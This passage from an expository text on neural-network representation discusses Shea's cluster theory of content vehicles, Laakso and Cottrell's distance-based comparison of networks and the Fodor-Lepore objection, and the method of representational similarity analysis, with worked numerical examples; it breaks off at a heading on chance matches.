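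### Clusters as the vehicles of content

Shea asks whether the network uses the clusters. He begins with the vehicles of content, which are the physical states, or classes of states, that carry a representational content. In a printed sentence, the ink shape "cat" is a vehicle and its content is cats. He argues that we need to know which of a hidden layer's states do the representing before we ask what the layer represents. *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (Shea 2007) takes the same approach, proposing a way to identify the vehicles and using it to argue that networks do represent.

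He sets four requirements for a description of the vehicles:

- It must abstract from particular weights and activation patterns.
- It must still capture a property of the network that could be the mechanism by which it does the task.
- It must be able to apply to other networks trained on the same task.
- It must help explain why a network gives correct answers to inputs outside its training set.

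Fitting the training examples does not by itself explain why a network succeeds on new inputs. The last requirement is a response to sceptics who say that a network merely fits those examples and that there is nothing more to explain.

Shea argues against the common assumption that each hidden unit represents whatever the inputs that activate it have in common, and that a pattern across the layer represents a mixture of these features. According to Shea, Clark held this view about networks without feedback, despite his interest in cluster analysis.

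One difficulty is that the contents quickly become strange. A unit that responds to lipstick and wild boars would have to represent something like "lipstick or wild boar". Adding or removing one unit also changes the content of every pattern in the layer, so two networks that succeed at the same task will rarely have any contents in common. Shea also considers it absurd that the view gives content to an untrained network, whose units respond to some inputs more than others only because of their random weights.

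He proposes that the vehicles are clusters. After training, the analyst plots the hidden patterns for the training inputs that the network gets right. Each cluster is a group of points that lie close to one another and relatively far from the others. On this theory, an untrained network has no vehicles. But that conclusion may depend more on the restriction to correct answers than on the clustering, since similar inputs can produce similar patterns even with random weights.

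Shea chooses closeness because nearby points are similar inputs to the next layer. Training requires the output layer to bring together all inputs that need the same answer, though they may be widely scattered at the input layer. He argues that a hidden layer can make progress by moving these inputs closer together, because the next layer will then treat them alike. He concludes that closeness is the causally important factor in the layer-by-layer progress towards the output.

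One objection to explaining a network by its clusters is that the exact activation pattern causes the activity in the next layer, so the cluster causes nothing. Shea replies that the same problem arises for every description above the lowest physical level. A computer treats every voltage between, say, 0 and 1.4 volts as a 0, and we still explain what it does in terms of 0s and 1s. The reply is fair, but it depends on the next stage treating all members of a class alike. Chip designers ensure this for voltages, but researchers have to check it for clusters.

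The argument depends mostly on new inputs. Shea cites several modelling studies in which new inputs produced patterns within existing clusters, much as "zog" took the place of "man" in Elman's tree. A new input has a different code from any training input, so a description in terms of exact codes and patterns doesn't show why the network succeeds. Described in terms of clusters, the network does what it did before, taking the input to a familiar cluster and from there to an output. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck, so the new inputs must share some task-relevant property with the training inputs in that cluster, and the network must be using the cluster to track it.

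Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the code for a new input may be very similar to the code for an old one. A seven-letter window that is new to NETtalk may share six letters with one it was trained on, and a network that responded only to this overlap would also place the new pattern near the old one. The "zog" result is more convincing because the code for "zog" was equally distant from the codes for all other words. Another good test would be to find new inputs whose neighbours in the hidden layer differ from those in the input layer.

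Shea also argues from cases where networks fail on new inputs. He repeats a story from Clark's book about a network that learned to pick out photographs containing tanks but failed on a new batch. The photographs with tanks had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so the network had learned to detect the light. The researchers never published this result, so it is an illustration rather than evidence. Mozer and Smolensky documented a technique in which they deleted the hidden units that contributed least to performance and retrained the network, which then did better on new inputs. Shea suggests that this works by encouraging clusters. He also proposes removing one cluster's contribution to see whether performance drops only on the inputs in that cluster, but he did not run this test himself.

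### What a cluster represents and how it can be wrong

Under Shea's rule for content, activity within a cluster represents the current input as having a certain property. The training inputs in the cluster must share this property, and it must distinguish them from the inputs in the layer's other clusters. The property must also be relevant to whether an input has the properties that the output units stand for, either as a cause or as part of what it is to have them.

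Suppose network A's task is to pronounce letters, and its hidden layer has one cluster for a and e and another for t and d. Unlike t and d, a and e are vowels and have no tall stroke. Either description of the first cluster, "vowel" or "no tall stroke", meets the first two conditions. Only "vowel" meets the third, because a letter's height doesn't affect how it sounds. The first cluster therefore represents the current letter as a vowel.

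The rule also has to exclude contrived properties. If every input in a cluster is red, every one is also "red or blue or green or yellow". Shea excludes such properties because they don't feature in natural laws, and he leaves it to the metaphysics of properties to explain why.

The content of a hidden cluster is derivative because it depends on the meaning of the outputs, which comes from the person who trained the network. Shea accepts this and aims to describe the hidden layer by starting from outputs that already have content.

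The training inputs determine where the clusters lie, and the network misrepresents a new input if the input's hidden pattern falls in a cluster that represents a property it lacks. Suppose a badly printed d gives network A the hidden pattern (0.8, 0.2). This is 0.1 from the pattern for e and about 0.8 from the usual one for d. The hidden layer therefore wrongly represents the letter as a vowel. This error will usually make the output wrong, though a later error might cancel it. The output can also be wrong when the hidden layer is right, for example if the network correctly represents e as a vowel but gives it the sound of a.

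This answers most of Stich's questions. Clusters are the vehicles (the things that represent), the rule determines their content, and a network can misrepresent an input by putting it in the wrong cluster. The theory is less exact about when representation begins, because clusters form gradually and may have vague boundaries. Shea considers it an advantage that the theory allows entirely new vehicles to develop. His *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* uses connectionist networks to argue against a basic assumption in the debate over the philosopher Jerry Fodor's claim that concepts are largely innate.

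The rule doesn't always support the labels that analysts choose. Shea accepts Elman's labels, including "animate" and "human", as examples of what hidden layers can track. But predicting the next word in Elman's text depends on which slots in the templates a word can fill, and whether the word refers to a human being makes no further difference. Applied strictly, the rule implies that these clusters represent how words are used in that text, which is close to Thornton's description of them.

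Shea also misdescribes NETtalk. Most of its output units stood for features of articulation, but he says that each stood for one phoneme, and that the outputs therefore did not mark the distinction between vowels and consonants at all. Bullinaria's network, which did have one output unit per phoneme, is a better example of a distinction that the hidden layer adds.

### When clusters and processing come apart

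Shea's claim that closeness in state space ensures similar treatment by the next layer, whatever the weights, is too strong. In a small counterexample, six inputs produce the patterns below in a hidden layer of two units.

| Desired output | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | (0.1, 0.45) | (0.5, 0.45) | (0.9, 0.45) |
| On | (0.1, 0.55) | (0.5, 0.55) | (0.9, 0.55) |

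An output unit has weights of 0 and 20 from the two hidden units and switches on when its total input reaches 10. It receives 9 from every pattern in the top row and 11 from every pattern in the bottom row, so it classifies all six correctly. But each pattern's nearest neighbour, at a distance of 0.1, is in the other row, while neighbours in the same row are 0.4 apart. A cluster tree therefore starts by joining three pairs, each with one pattern from each row, and none of its clusters matches the distinction the output unit makes. "Pint" and "tint" in Bullinaria's network are a real example.

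The clusters can also change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Many modern networks use an activation function that leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If the hidden units in this example work that way, we can multiply everything that enters the second hidden unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The output unit then receives the same totals as before for every input. But the second unit's values are now 4.5 and 5.5, so the rows are 1 apart, and a tree gives two clusters that match the outputs exactly. Raw distances therefore depend partly on the scale of each unit's activity, which need not affect what the network does. The S-shaped function in older networks prevents this particular change because it limits how active a unit can become.

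Shea recognises a related problem with linear networks, whose units pass on their total input without applying a threshold or curve. Smolensky had shown that one can transform the weights of such a network so that only one hidden unit is active at a time, without changing the network's outputs. A description by single units would then do just as well as one by clusters. Shea replies that almost all interesting networks are non-linear. This is true, but the rescaled example is also non-linear, so non-linearity alone doesn't make the clusters stable.

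The opposite problem arises when the next layer responds similarly to distant points, as an output unit with weights of 1 and 1 does to a and t in network A. If the hidden layer fed only that unit, the gap between vowels and consonants would have almost no effect on the network's output, but the content rule would still require a distinct content for each cluster.

To deal with such cases, Shea suggests a refinement he calls processing topography analysis. At each point in the state space, the analyst measures how much a small change in the hidden pattern alters the next layer's response. The analyst draws boundaries where the response changes sharply, then splits clusters that cross a boundary and merges clusters that have none between them. In the example with six inputs, the boundary would correctly run between the two rows on either scale.

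The refinement requires the onward weights as well as the table of distances. Shea also says that the analyst should consider the possible contents when deciding which clusters to split or merge, and prefer a division that gives them simple contents. The original plan was to identify the vehicles without reference to content, but he accepts that vehicles and contents have to be worked out together. This is defensible, but it means that simple, sensible contents are no longer independent evidence that the clusters are real. He presents the method as an untested suggestion.

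Position within a cluster can matter too. In the more radical version of the proposal, every pattern in a cluster counts as the same state, just as a range of voltages counts as the same state in a computer. This can't fully explain a network that pronounces text, because all the vowels would be in the same state even though they need different sounds. The information that separates a from e is in the differences within the vowel cluster. Shea therefore allows several levels of description, with smaller clusters inside larger ones. If we keep dividing the clusters, each input eventually has its own, and the description contains as much detail as the full table of distances. In his more modest version, the centres of the clusters are the basic vehicles and any other pattern is a combination of them, so differences within a cluster still matter.

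Hinton's family network is difficult for both versions. Shea cites it as a case of hidden structure that clusters can track, but single units encoded the main features, including nationality. People who share one of these features often differ in the others, so no cluster of people is likely to represent nationality alone. For layers in which some clusters are combinations of others, Shea suggests using principal components, but he expects most components to correspond to a region that a cluster occupies, and a component for nationality probably would not. The single-unit description, which Shea rejects, is simpler and more accurate for this network.

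For networks with feedback, whose hidden state keeps changing, Shea moves from clusters to processes. The vehicles are then attractors (states the network tends towards from many starting points) or the principal components that account for most of its movement through state space. Clark had suggested something similar for these networks. Shea's approach partly addresses Clark's concern about change over time, but it also means that the cluster tree no longer identifies the vehicles.

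### How much of Thornton's objection remains

Shea's theory provides a reply to the claim that a cluster tree is primarily about the training environment. An analyst needs the training inputs to find the clusters, but each cluster is a region of the hidden layer's state space and can then be described without mentioning those inputs. The weights leading to the next layer act on the patterns in that region. Finch and Chater built their tree from word counts, which don't feed into a next layer, so it can't help explain how anything produces an output. This reply depends on evidence that a cluster's members affect the next layer in similar ways, which a tree alone doesn't provide.

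The theory does not show that the categories originate in the network. To explain success on new inputs, Shea must appeal to a property of the inputs, so he relies on the environment as much as Thornton does. The two explanations are compatible. Word statistics explain why a network that predicts well would separate nouns from verbs, and the weights explain how that separation affects its predictions.

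New inputs do not show that the network did more than sample word statistics either, because counting the neighbours of "zog" in the new sentences would have placed it near "man" too. The patterns for individual occurrences of a word in Elman's network are more useful for testing this. Finch and Chater's method gives each word a single list of counts, and so a single place in the tree, which they name as a weakness for words such as "fire" that can be a noun or a verb. Elman's hidden layer had a different pattern for each occurrence of "boy", and these patterns were grouped partly by position in the sentence. Counts over longer sequences might also recover some of this structure. An analyst could measure how much by building both trees from the same text, with one point for each occurrence.

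## Comparing two networks through the distances among their own activations

An analyst can measure how alike two trees are by comparing the distances that produced them. For example, one tree might be built from word counts and the other from a hidden layer, or both might be among the three NETtalk trees. The distances also contain detail that the trees lose. In network A's complete-linkage tree, every vowel joins every consonant at a height of 1.063, although the four vowel-consonant distances range from 0.721 to 1.063.

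Suppose network B reads the same letters but has three hidden units. Its patterns are (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) for a, (0.3, 0.8, 0.5) for e, (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) for t and (0.8, 0.3, 0.6) for d. Because of the correspondence problem, we can't compare A's patterns with B's directly, but we can measure the distance between each pair of letters' patterns within each network.

| Pair | a–e | a–t | a–d | e–t | e–d | t–d |
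|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | 0.224 | 1.063 | 0.943 | 0.860 | 0.721 | 0.316 |
| **Network B** | 0.141 | 0.995 | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.714 | 0.245 |

The two rows have a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is second-order similarity, a similarity in the relations among each system's patterns rather than in the patterns themselves.

### From the shapes of states to a theory of vision

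The idea comes from psychology. In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked people to judge how similar 15 American states are in shape, comparing them in all 105 pairs. People did this once from the states' names alone, so they had to imagine the shapes, and once from drawn outlines. The two sets of judgements were nearly the same, and both followed identifiable properties of the outlines.

Shepard and Chipman concluded that we should expect the relations among internal representations to correspond to the relations among their objects, rather than expect each representation to resemble its object. The brain state that represents a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to the brain state for a rectangle than to the one for a green flash. They called this correspondence a second-order isomorphism.

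Their result showed that researchers could study the relations among representations without first knowing what form the representations take. It doesn't establish what that form is, because someone who remembered only verbal facts, such as that Colorado is a rectangle, might give similar answers whether or not they saw the outlines.

In 1998, the vision scientist Shimon Edelman generalized this idea, arguing that a visual system represents the similarities among shapes and does not need to reconstruct the geometry of each one. Part of his evidence was that people are often poor at estimating properties such as the local curvature of a surface, yet good at judging which shapes are alike. When experimenters generated shapes by varying a few numerical parameters, they could use people's similarity judgements to recover how the shapes were arranged in the space of those parameters.

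Edelman also proposed a mechanism in which a small number of modules each respond most strongly to one reference shape, and more weakly the less the object in view resembles it. Together, the responses place the object in an internal space, much as distances from a few landmarks give a position on a map. This works for new objects too, because an unfamiliar shape still resembles each reference shape to some degree.

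How faithful such a representation is depends on which relations between shapes in the world it preserves. At the least, it must give different shapes different positions. If it also preserves each shape's nearest neighbour, the system can generalise by treating a new shape like the closest known one. If it preserves the whole ranking of distances, one can recover the original arrangement almost completely.

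In Edelman's theory, similarities inside the system correspond to similarities among objects outside it. The modules connect the two because the objects cause the modules' responses. Comparing two networks' distance tables doesn't require this connection to the world.

### State-space semantics and the challenge to it

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that two activation patterns in a neural network are similar in meaning to the extent that they lie close together in the network's state space, a view known as state-space semantics. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) lists some psychological findings that this view would explain. People largely agree about which things are similar, they identify a word faster after a related word, and they treat some members of a category as more typical than others.

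Churchland illustrated the idea with a space for faces. Each dimension is a feature that people notice, such as the width of the nose, and a face's position gives its value on each feature. He drew three dimensions but thought the real number was probably at least twenty.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this account gives no criterion for when two people share a concept. If similar concepts are those with similar positions in the same space, we need to know when your space and mine are the same. Fodor and Lepore argued that the spaces must at least have the same semantic dimensions. To establish that, we would have to know whether one of your dimensions means the same as one of mine, but the theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning.

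The difficulty seems worse for artificial networks because of the correspondence problem. If a representation's content is its position along a hidden layer's dimensions, two networks whose units don't match can't have representations with the same content.

State-space semantics is a form of semantic holism, the view that each content depends on its relations to the others. On this view, if nobody can establish that two people's contents stand in the same relations, nobody can establish that two people ever mean the same thing. Fodor and Lepore considered this intolerable, arguing that it would make communication, language learning and psychological explanation impossible.

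Laakso and Cottrell accept that contents depend on their relations to one another, but argue that these relations can be compared across networks. They propose that points in two activation spaces represent the same thing if they stand in the same distance relations to the other points in their own spaces. The two spaces then don't need matching dimensions, or even the same number of them.

### Networks with different senses

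Laakso and Cottrell tested their proposal on small networks that had to classify colours, with one output unit each for red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data were readings of how much light 627 colour samples gave off at different wavelengths. The researchers kept 12 readings per sample and encoded them in different ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species.

| Encoding | What the input units receive | Number of input units |
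|---|---|---|
| Real | Each reading as a number between 0 and 1 | 12 |
| Binary | Each reading as eight binary digits | 96 |
| Gaussian | Each reading as a bump of activity across five units | 60 |
| Sequential | The sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit per digit | 3 |

The sequential code contains no wavelengths. A network can still learn from it because the list was sorted by colour, with 115 reds first, then 120 yellows, and so on. But the code distorts this order. For example, sample 245 becomes (0.2, 0.4, 0.5), which is as far from sample 244, its neighbour in the list, as it is from sample 345, a hundred places away.

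For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks from different random weights, each with three hidden units. They used 523 samples for training and the other 104 to decide when to stop. They then recorded the hidden units' activation pattern for each sample, measured the Euclidean distance between every pair of patterns within a network, and correlated each network's distances with every other network's. With 627 samples, each network has 196,251 distances.

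Like any comparison of distances, this one is unaffected by rotations of the state space. Because it uses correlation, it is also unaffected by scale, so doubling every distance in one network would not change the result. Laakso and Cottrell had considered comparing cluster trees instead, but they knew of no accepted way to measure how similar two trees are. *Representational similarity analysis* later used the same kind of comparison to relate networks to brains.

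Correlations between networks with the same encoding were all above 0.87. Correlations across the real, binary and Gaussian encodings were all above 0.8, and those between these networks and the sequential networks were somewhat lower.

The agreement across encodings is less impressive because three of the encodings were already similar. Laakso and Cottrell also correlated the distances among the inputs themselves and found, to their surprise, a correlation of nearly 1 between the real and Gaussian encodings, and about 0.6 between the binary encoding and each of those. Two networks that simply passed along the real and Gaussian inputs would therefore have agreed almost perfectly. The binary networks are better evidence, because their hidden layers were more similar to those of the other two groups than their inputs were. The sequential encoding was almost uncorrelated with the others, so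 it provides the hardest test of whether networks with different encodings can arrange their activations in the same way.

### Layers of different sizes

In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. They used the real encoding, now with all 61 readings per sample, and a version of the sequential encoding. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The table gives the average correlations for the rest and for ten extra networks per encoding, each with five hidden units.

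| Encoding | With networks of other sizes | With the network's own inputs | Among ten networks with five hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.934 | 0.232 | 0.929 |
| Sequential | 0.934 | 0.333 | 0.944 |

Networks of different sizes agreed about as closely as networks of the same size. The middle column is a control for the possibility that the hidden layers merely copied their inputs, which would have made them agree without having learned anything. The distances among their activations were only weakly related to those among the inputs.

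A network with three hidden units and one with ten can arrange 627 colours in nearly the same way. This is good evidence that two networks can be compared even if they don't have the same dimensions.

The evidence that different senses lead to the same arrangement is much weaker. The correlation between networks with real and sequential encodings was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was most likely because they had trained these networks for less time. But networks that shared an encoding were trained on the same shorter schedule and still correlated at over 0.9, so the encoding mattered far more than the number of hidden units for these networks.

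Another useful control would have been to compare the hidden layers with the desired outputs. All the networks had to give the same five answers, and a layer can do this by forming five tight groups of patterns. Any two layers with five tight, evenly spaced groups would have nearly perfectly correlated distances, even if they differed in other ways. A high correlation might therefore show little more than that both networks had learned to separate the five colours, as training required. The correlation of 0.3 between the real and sequential networks suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since they also had the same five answers to learn. But Laakso and Cottrell reported neither this comparison nor one with untrained networks, so we don't know how much of the agreement came from the shared answers.

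### Does the same arrangement mean the same content?

Churchland adopted the result at once. He subtitled a 1998 article "the Fodor-Lepore Challenge Answered" and called Laakso and Cottrell's work "a decisive answer". He pointed out that their measure can compare networks even when they differ in connections, sensory inputs and number of neurons.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that Laakso and Cottrell had shown, at most, how two brains with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states. Fodor and Lepore had asked how two minds with different beliefs can have similar concepts. In Churchland's space for faces, a dimension is a property such as nose width, whereas in the state space of a hidden layer it is the activity of one unit, which need not stand for any property. Fodor and Lepore accuse Churchland of moving between the two kinds of space without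 noticing. Even if we could match states across brains of different sizes, we would need a further argument that matching states have matching contents.

A simple case shows why that argument is needed. Suppose one network responds to temperatures of 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, and another to four evenly spaced musical notes. In each network's hidden layer, the four activation patterns lie at equal intervals along a line. If we pair the temperatures with the notes in order, from coldest and lowest to hottest and highest, the two sets of distances have a correlation of 1, even though one network responds to heat and the other to sound. The correlation would also be 1 if we reversed the order of the notes, so that the coldest temperature was paired with the highest note.

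Under Laakso and Cottrell's definition, 10 degrees would represent the same thing as both the lowest note and the highest note. They avoid this result in their experiments by labelling each hidden pattern with the sample that produced it, then comparing red sample 4 in one network with red sample 4 in the other. Because the points are already matched by label, the correlation measures whether the two networks organise the samples alike, which is a narrower question than whether they represent the same things.

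A defender of Churchland could make the labels part of a theory of content by saying that a pattern is about colour because coloured samples cause it, and that its position determines how the network classifies the colour. Fodor and Lepore anticipate this reply and ask why, if a causal link to red things is enough to give one representation its content, a causal link to dogs shouldn't be enough for the representation of dogs. If it is enough, positions in the space aren't needed to explain content.

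But a causal link alone leaves out how a network separates its inputs, which matters for explaining the network. Two networks could respond to the same 627 samples while one separated blue from green and the other gave them nearly identical patterns. The samples would cause the patterns in both networks, but only the first could name the two colours correctly. Shea similarly identifies the vehicles of content by their positions but takes their content from task-relevant properties of the inputs.

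### Concepts with extra dimensions

Fodor and Lepore also offer counterexamples. Suppose your concept of a rock and mine have the same position on three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. You also have a dimension for how animate things are, and you believe rocks are more animate than turtles. My smaller space fits inside yours, but our concepts of a rock are surely not alike.

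This is a problem for the idea that concepts match whenever one space fits inside another, which Fodor and Lepore take from a passage where Churchland compares shapes embedded in spaces of different dimensions. The method that Laakso and Cottrell used avoids the problem because an extra dimension changes the distances. Suppose a rock is 0.1 from a brick and 0.5 from a turtle on the three dimensions we share. On your fourth dimension, the rock scores 0.9, the turtle 0.6 and the brick 0. For you, the rock is then √(0.1² + 0.9²), or about 0.91, from the brick and √(0.5² + 0.3²), or about 0.58, from the turtle. The turtle is now nearer than the brick, which would lower the correlation between your distances and mine.

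Another of their examples is harder to answer. You believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while I have never heard of Guadalajara. How many such differences can there be before our concepts of Nebraska stop being similar? A correlation measures the degree of similarity but doesn't set a threshold for how much is enough. Calculating one also requires a pattern in each mind to compare. Researchers can show the same colour sample to two networks, but they can't present Nebraska to two people in the same way. They could use the word "Nebraska", but that would assume both people mean the same thing by it.

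Fodor and Lepore doubt that a measure of similarity would be much use to a theory of meaning. The sentence "Nixon is dead" is not true if Nixon is in a coma on his deathbed, however similar that is to being dead. Explaining behaviour requires the same exactness. A landscape with a tiger in it may closely resemble one without, but a person needs to respond to them differently. Any two things are similar in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which respect that is, but a single correlation over all pairs of inputs doesn't identify it.

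They guess that Churchland would dismiss these demands as belonging to an old idea of what semantics is for. Whether he could do so depends on what a theory of human thought has to explain. Comparing two colour networks is a more modest aim, and degrees of similarity are enough for it. The tiger example is still a useful warning, because two networks may match on almost every pair of inputs but differ on the few that matter most.

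Part of the dispute arises because Fodor and Lepore asked about semantic dimensions, while Laakso and Cottrell restated the question in terms of hidden units. The change is harmless if content consists only of relations among points, as Laakso and Cottrell assume, because then no dimension needs a meaning. If content depends on what the dimensions stand for, as in Churchland's example of faces, their experiments don't address Fodor and Lepore's question. The experiments did refute the suggestion that nobody could measure whether two networks of different sizes have similar relations among their states. But the example of temperatures and notes shows that such relations alone don't determine what the states represent.

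### Faces and colours

The colour networks might have agreed because colours have an unusually clear structure. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to a wider range of networks and tasks, and the results depended on the task.

Townsend found that networks classifying pictures of faces could differ in how they arranged the face categories, and that these arrangements might reflect artificial relations instead of what people would call facial similarity. Networks that classified various aspects of colour were much more consistent, and their arrangements matched the structure of human colour judgements.

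A likely reason for the difference is that a network only has to tell people apart to name their faces. If Ann, Beth and Carol each have their own output unit, the network can name them correctly no matter whether Ann's patterns lie nearer to Beth's or to Carol's. Colours shade into one another, so a bluish green has to lie near the border between blue and green. This constrains the arrangement of patterns more, so two networks that meet the constraints will tend to have similar arrangements.

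Townsend sees the colour results as support for the view that a network's states represent a domain by sharing its structure, and they do make that view more plausible for colour. However, the colour categories that people teach a network already reflect human perception, so some of the match with human judgements may come from the training labels. The face networks are a problem for any general version of the view. If two of them name the same people correctly but arrange them differently, shared structure can't be what makes both networks' states represent those people.

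### Working out the labels from the similarities

In Laakso and Cottrell's method, the researcher knows which pattern belongs to which input. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, removed this knowledge and tried to recover it from the similarities between patterns. He was interested in consciousness and wanted to know whether relations inside a network could determine what its parts represent without an outside convention. The same string of bits can be read as a picture or as music, depending on the program, but an experience of red doesn't seem open to reinterpretation in this way.

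Lässig's networks classified images of handwritten digits and had ten output units, one per digit. He compared these units by their incoming weights rather than their activity. Each unit has 50 incoming weights from the last hidden layer, and he measured how similar in direction each unit's weight vector was to every other unit's. This gave a ten-by-ten table of similarities for each network.

He then shuffled the output units so that their order no longer indicated which digit each one stood for. To identify them, he averaged the tables of five networks whose unit order he knew. For each of ten other networks, he tried all 3,628,800 orders of the units and chose the one that brought its table closest to the average.

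For networks trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off some hidden units during training, this identified every digit correctly. For networks trained in the standard way, it identified 38%, and for untrained networks 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The two groups of trained networks recognised digits almost equally well, even though dropout gave networks a much more consistent structure than standard training did.

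The number of units also mattered. With only two output units from the dropout networks, the method did no better than guessing, because the single similarity between two units stays the same when they are swapped, just as the distances along the line of temperatures stay the same when it is reversed. As Lässig added units, the method improved relative to guessing, and with all ten it made no mistakes. When he trained a second network to identify the units, it did much worse if it received only one unit's similarities to the others, without the similarities among those other units.

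These results make the case of the temperatures and notes look less typical. Many domains could share a structure as simple as four evenly spaced points on a line, but ten points with uneven similarities are more distinctive. Lässig also trained a classifier to tell from the output weights whether a network had learned digits or types of clothing. It was right 99.8% of the time for dropout networks and 84.3% for standard ones, so these two domains usually produce different structures.

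Lässig also shuffled the input units, each of which receives one pixel, and tried to recover each pixel's distance from the centre of the image. Predictions from the similarities among the input units' outgoing weights accounted for 84% of the variance in standard networks and 70% in dropout networks. Lässig could not explain why standard training gave the better result this time. Distance from the centre is easier to recover than exact position, because it doesn't distinguish left from right.

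Lässig argues that his procedures discover a structure that is already in the networks, and so are not an outside convention like the program that reads a string of bits as music. They do discover the structure, but the names of the digits came from a reference table based on networks whose digits he already knew. Without the table, the search could have matched the units of one network to those of another, but could not have established that any of them stood for a 7. Lässig acknowledges that he measured ambiguity only within a known context, which included the type of network and the data. He suggests that a decoder trained on many kinds of network might learn to infer the context too. Such a decoder would still learn the digits' names from labelled examples. If someone trained a network on ten invented symbols that resembled one another in just the ways that the digits do, the decoder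 would call them 0 to 9.

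## Representational similarity analysis: the procedure and its first major study

A researcher who compares a network with a brain usually knows which input produced each pattern, so they don't need to recover the labels as Lässig did. The harder problem is that the measurements are of different kinds. Researchers can measure a neuron's firing rate or a model unit's activation value. A voxel in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scan gives a slow signal that depends on blood oxygen and reflects tens of thousands of neurons. A person who judges how alike two pictures look gives a rating.

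Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini wrote *Representational similarity analysis* to solve this problem for neuroscience as a whole. The field's three branches measured brain activity, measured behaviour and built computational models, and their results were hard to relate quantitatively. The paper proposed computing an RDM in each branch and comparing the RDMs. For behaviour, a person's rating of how different two pictures look is already an entry in an RDM, and how often people confuse the two pictures can serve the same purpose.

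A hypothesis can provide an RDM even without a working model. For example, the claim that a brain region distinguishes only vowels from consonants predicts a 0 for each pair of letters in the same category and a 1 for every other pair. *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models* (Kriegeskorte, 2009) notes that until then researchers had connected network models of complex functions to brain data mainly through verbal theory.

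### What the method took from earlier work

*Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) calls its approach "deeply rooted in the similarity analyses of mathematical psychology" and cites Shepard and Chipman's experiment on the shapes of states. It also credits Edelman with a good introduction to the ideas and with pioneering their use on fMRI data. Edelman and his colleagues used multidimensional scaling to arrange objects by the similarity of the voxel patterns each object evoked. The arrangement was close to the one derived from people's similarity judgements, according to *Examining Similarity Structure*, a review of these methods in brain imaging.

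The same article lists Laakso and Cottrell's work among ten studies that had applied similarity analysis to brains or models. Kriegeskorte's 2009 review devotes a separate sentence to their comparison of networks, which anticipated RSA's central step. The review doesn't cite the cluster analyses of NETtalk or of Elman's network. Those analyses are linked to RSA through Laakso and Cottrell's 2000 article, *Content and cluster analysis*.

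*Representational maps in the brain*, a later review, adds another origin for the method, the practice of treating the activity of many separately recorded neurons as a single vector. In 2008, the method was new mainly in its scope and statistics. Kriegeskorte and his co-authors proposed it as a general framework for relating brains, species, measurement techniques and models.

Unlike cluster analysis, RSA keeps every distance and doesn't need groups or a tree, so it works equally well for inputs that vary continuously, such as a series of gradually changing shapes. But RSA correlates one RDM with another, so it needs a second RDM for the same inputs. An analyst with only one RDM can still inspect, cluster or plot it.

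Kriegeskorte was more concerned with another rival method, the pattern classifier, a program that learns to tell from brain activity which of a few categories a person is looking at. The researcher must choose the categories beforehand, so the classifier can't reveal that the brain divides the pictures differently. RSA instead treats each picture separately. Kriegeskorte concedes that a classifier may be better at detecting slight differences between two categories.

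### Comparing two tables of distances

The original measure of dissimilarity was 1 minus the correlation between two patterns. For patterns x and y across the same units, with means x̄ and ȳ, the correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

and the dissimilarity is 1 − r. It is 0 if the two patterns rise and fall together perfectly, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are exact opposites.

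Suppose a third imaginary network, C, reads the same letters as network A but has three hidden units. Its patterns are (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) for a, (0.2, 0.7, 0.0) for e, (0.8, 0.2, 0.7) for t and (0.9, 0.4, 0.6) for d. The patterns for a and e have a correlation of 0.92, so their dissimilarity is 0.08. The patterns for a and t have a correlation close to -1, so their dissimilarity is 2.00 after rounding.

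Correlation distance ignores a pattern's average activity and how widely activity varies across units. This is useful if a scanner picks up a stronger signal from one person than from another, but it can mislead when two pictures produce no response in a brain region. The region's patterns for them then contain only noise, so their correlation will be near 0 and their dissimilarity near 1, as if the region distinguished the pictures well. The Euclidean distance between the two weak patterns would be small.

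Correlation distance doesn't work for network A, which has only two hidden units, so the rest of this example uses Euclidean distance for both networks. The next step is to rank each network's six distances from smallest to largest.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in C | Rank in A | Rank in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a–e | 0.224 | 0.300 | 1 | 2 |
| t–d | 0.316 | 0.245 | 2 | 1 |
| e–d | 0.721 | 0.970 | 3 | 3 |
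| e–t | 0.860 | 1.049 | 4 | 5 |
| a–d | 0.943 | 1.025 | 5 | 4 |
| a–t | 1.063 | 1.109 | 6 | 6 |

For m pairs without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σg²/(m(m² − 1)), where g is the gap between a pair's two ranks. Four of the gaps here are 1 and the other two are 0, so the result is 1 − 24/210, or 0.886. The ordinary correlation between the distances is 0.96.

Rank correlation measures only how closely the two tables agree on the order of the pairs. It is the safer choice when there is no reason to expect the distances in a brain to be proportional to those in a model. However, Spearman's formula tends to favour models that predict many ties, such as one whose table contains only 0s and 1s for vowels and consonants. Newer software therefore offers variants that remove this advantage.

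Clustering gives the same two groups for both networks, {a, e} and {t, d}. Most of their agreement comes from this division. The table of 0s and 1s has an ordinary correlation of 0.99 with network C's distances, which is higher than network A's correlation with them. To check for agreement beyond this division, we can leave out the two within-category pairs and rank the other four. The rank correlation between the networks is then 0.8, so there is some further agreement, but four pairs are not much evidence.

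### Whether a match could be chance

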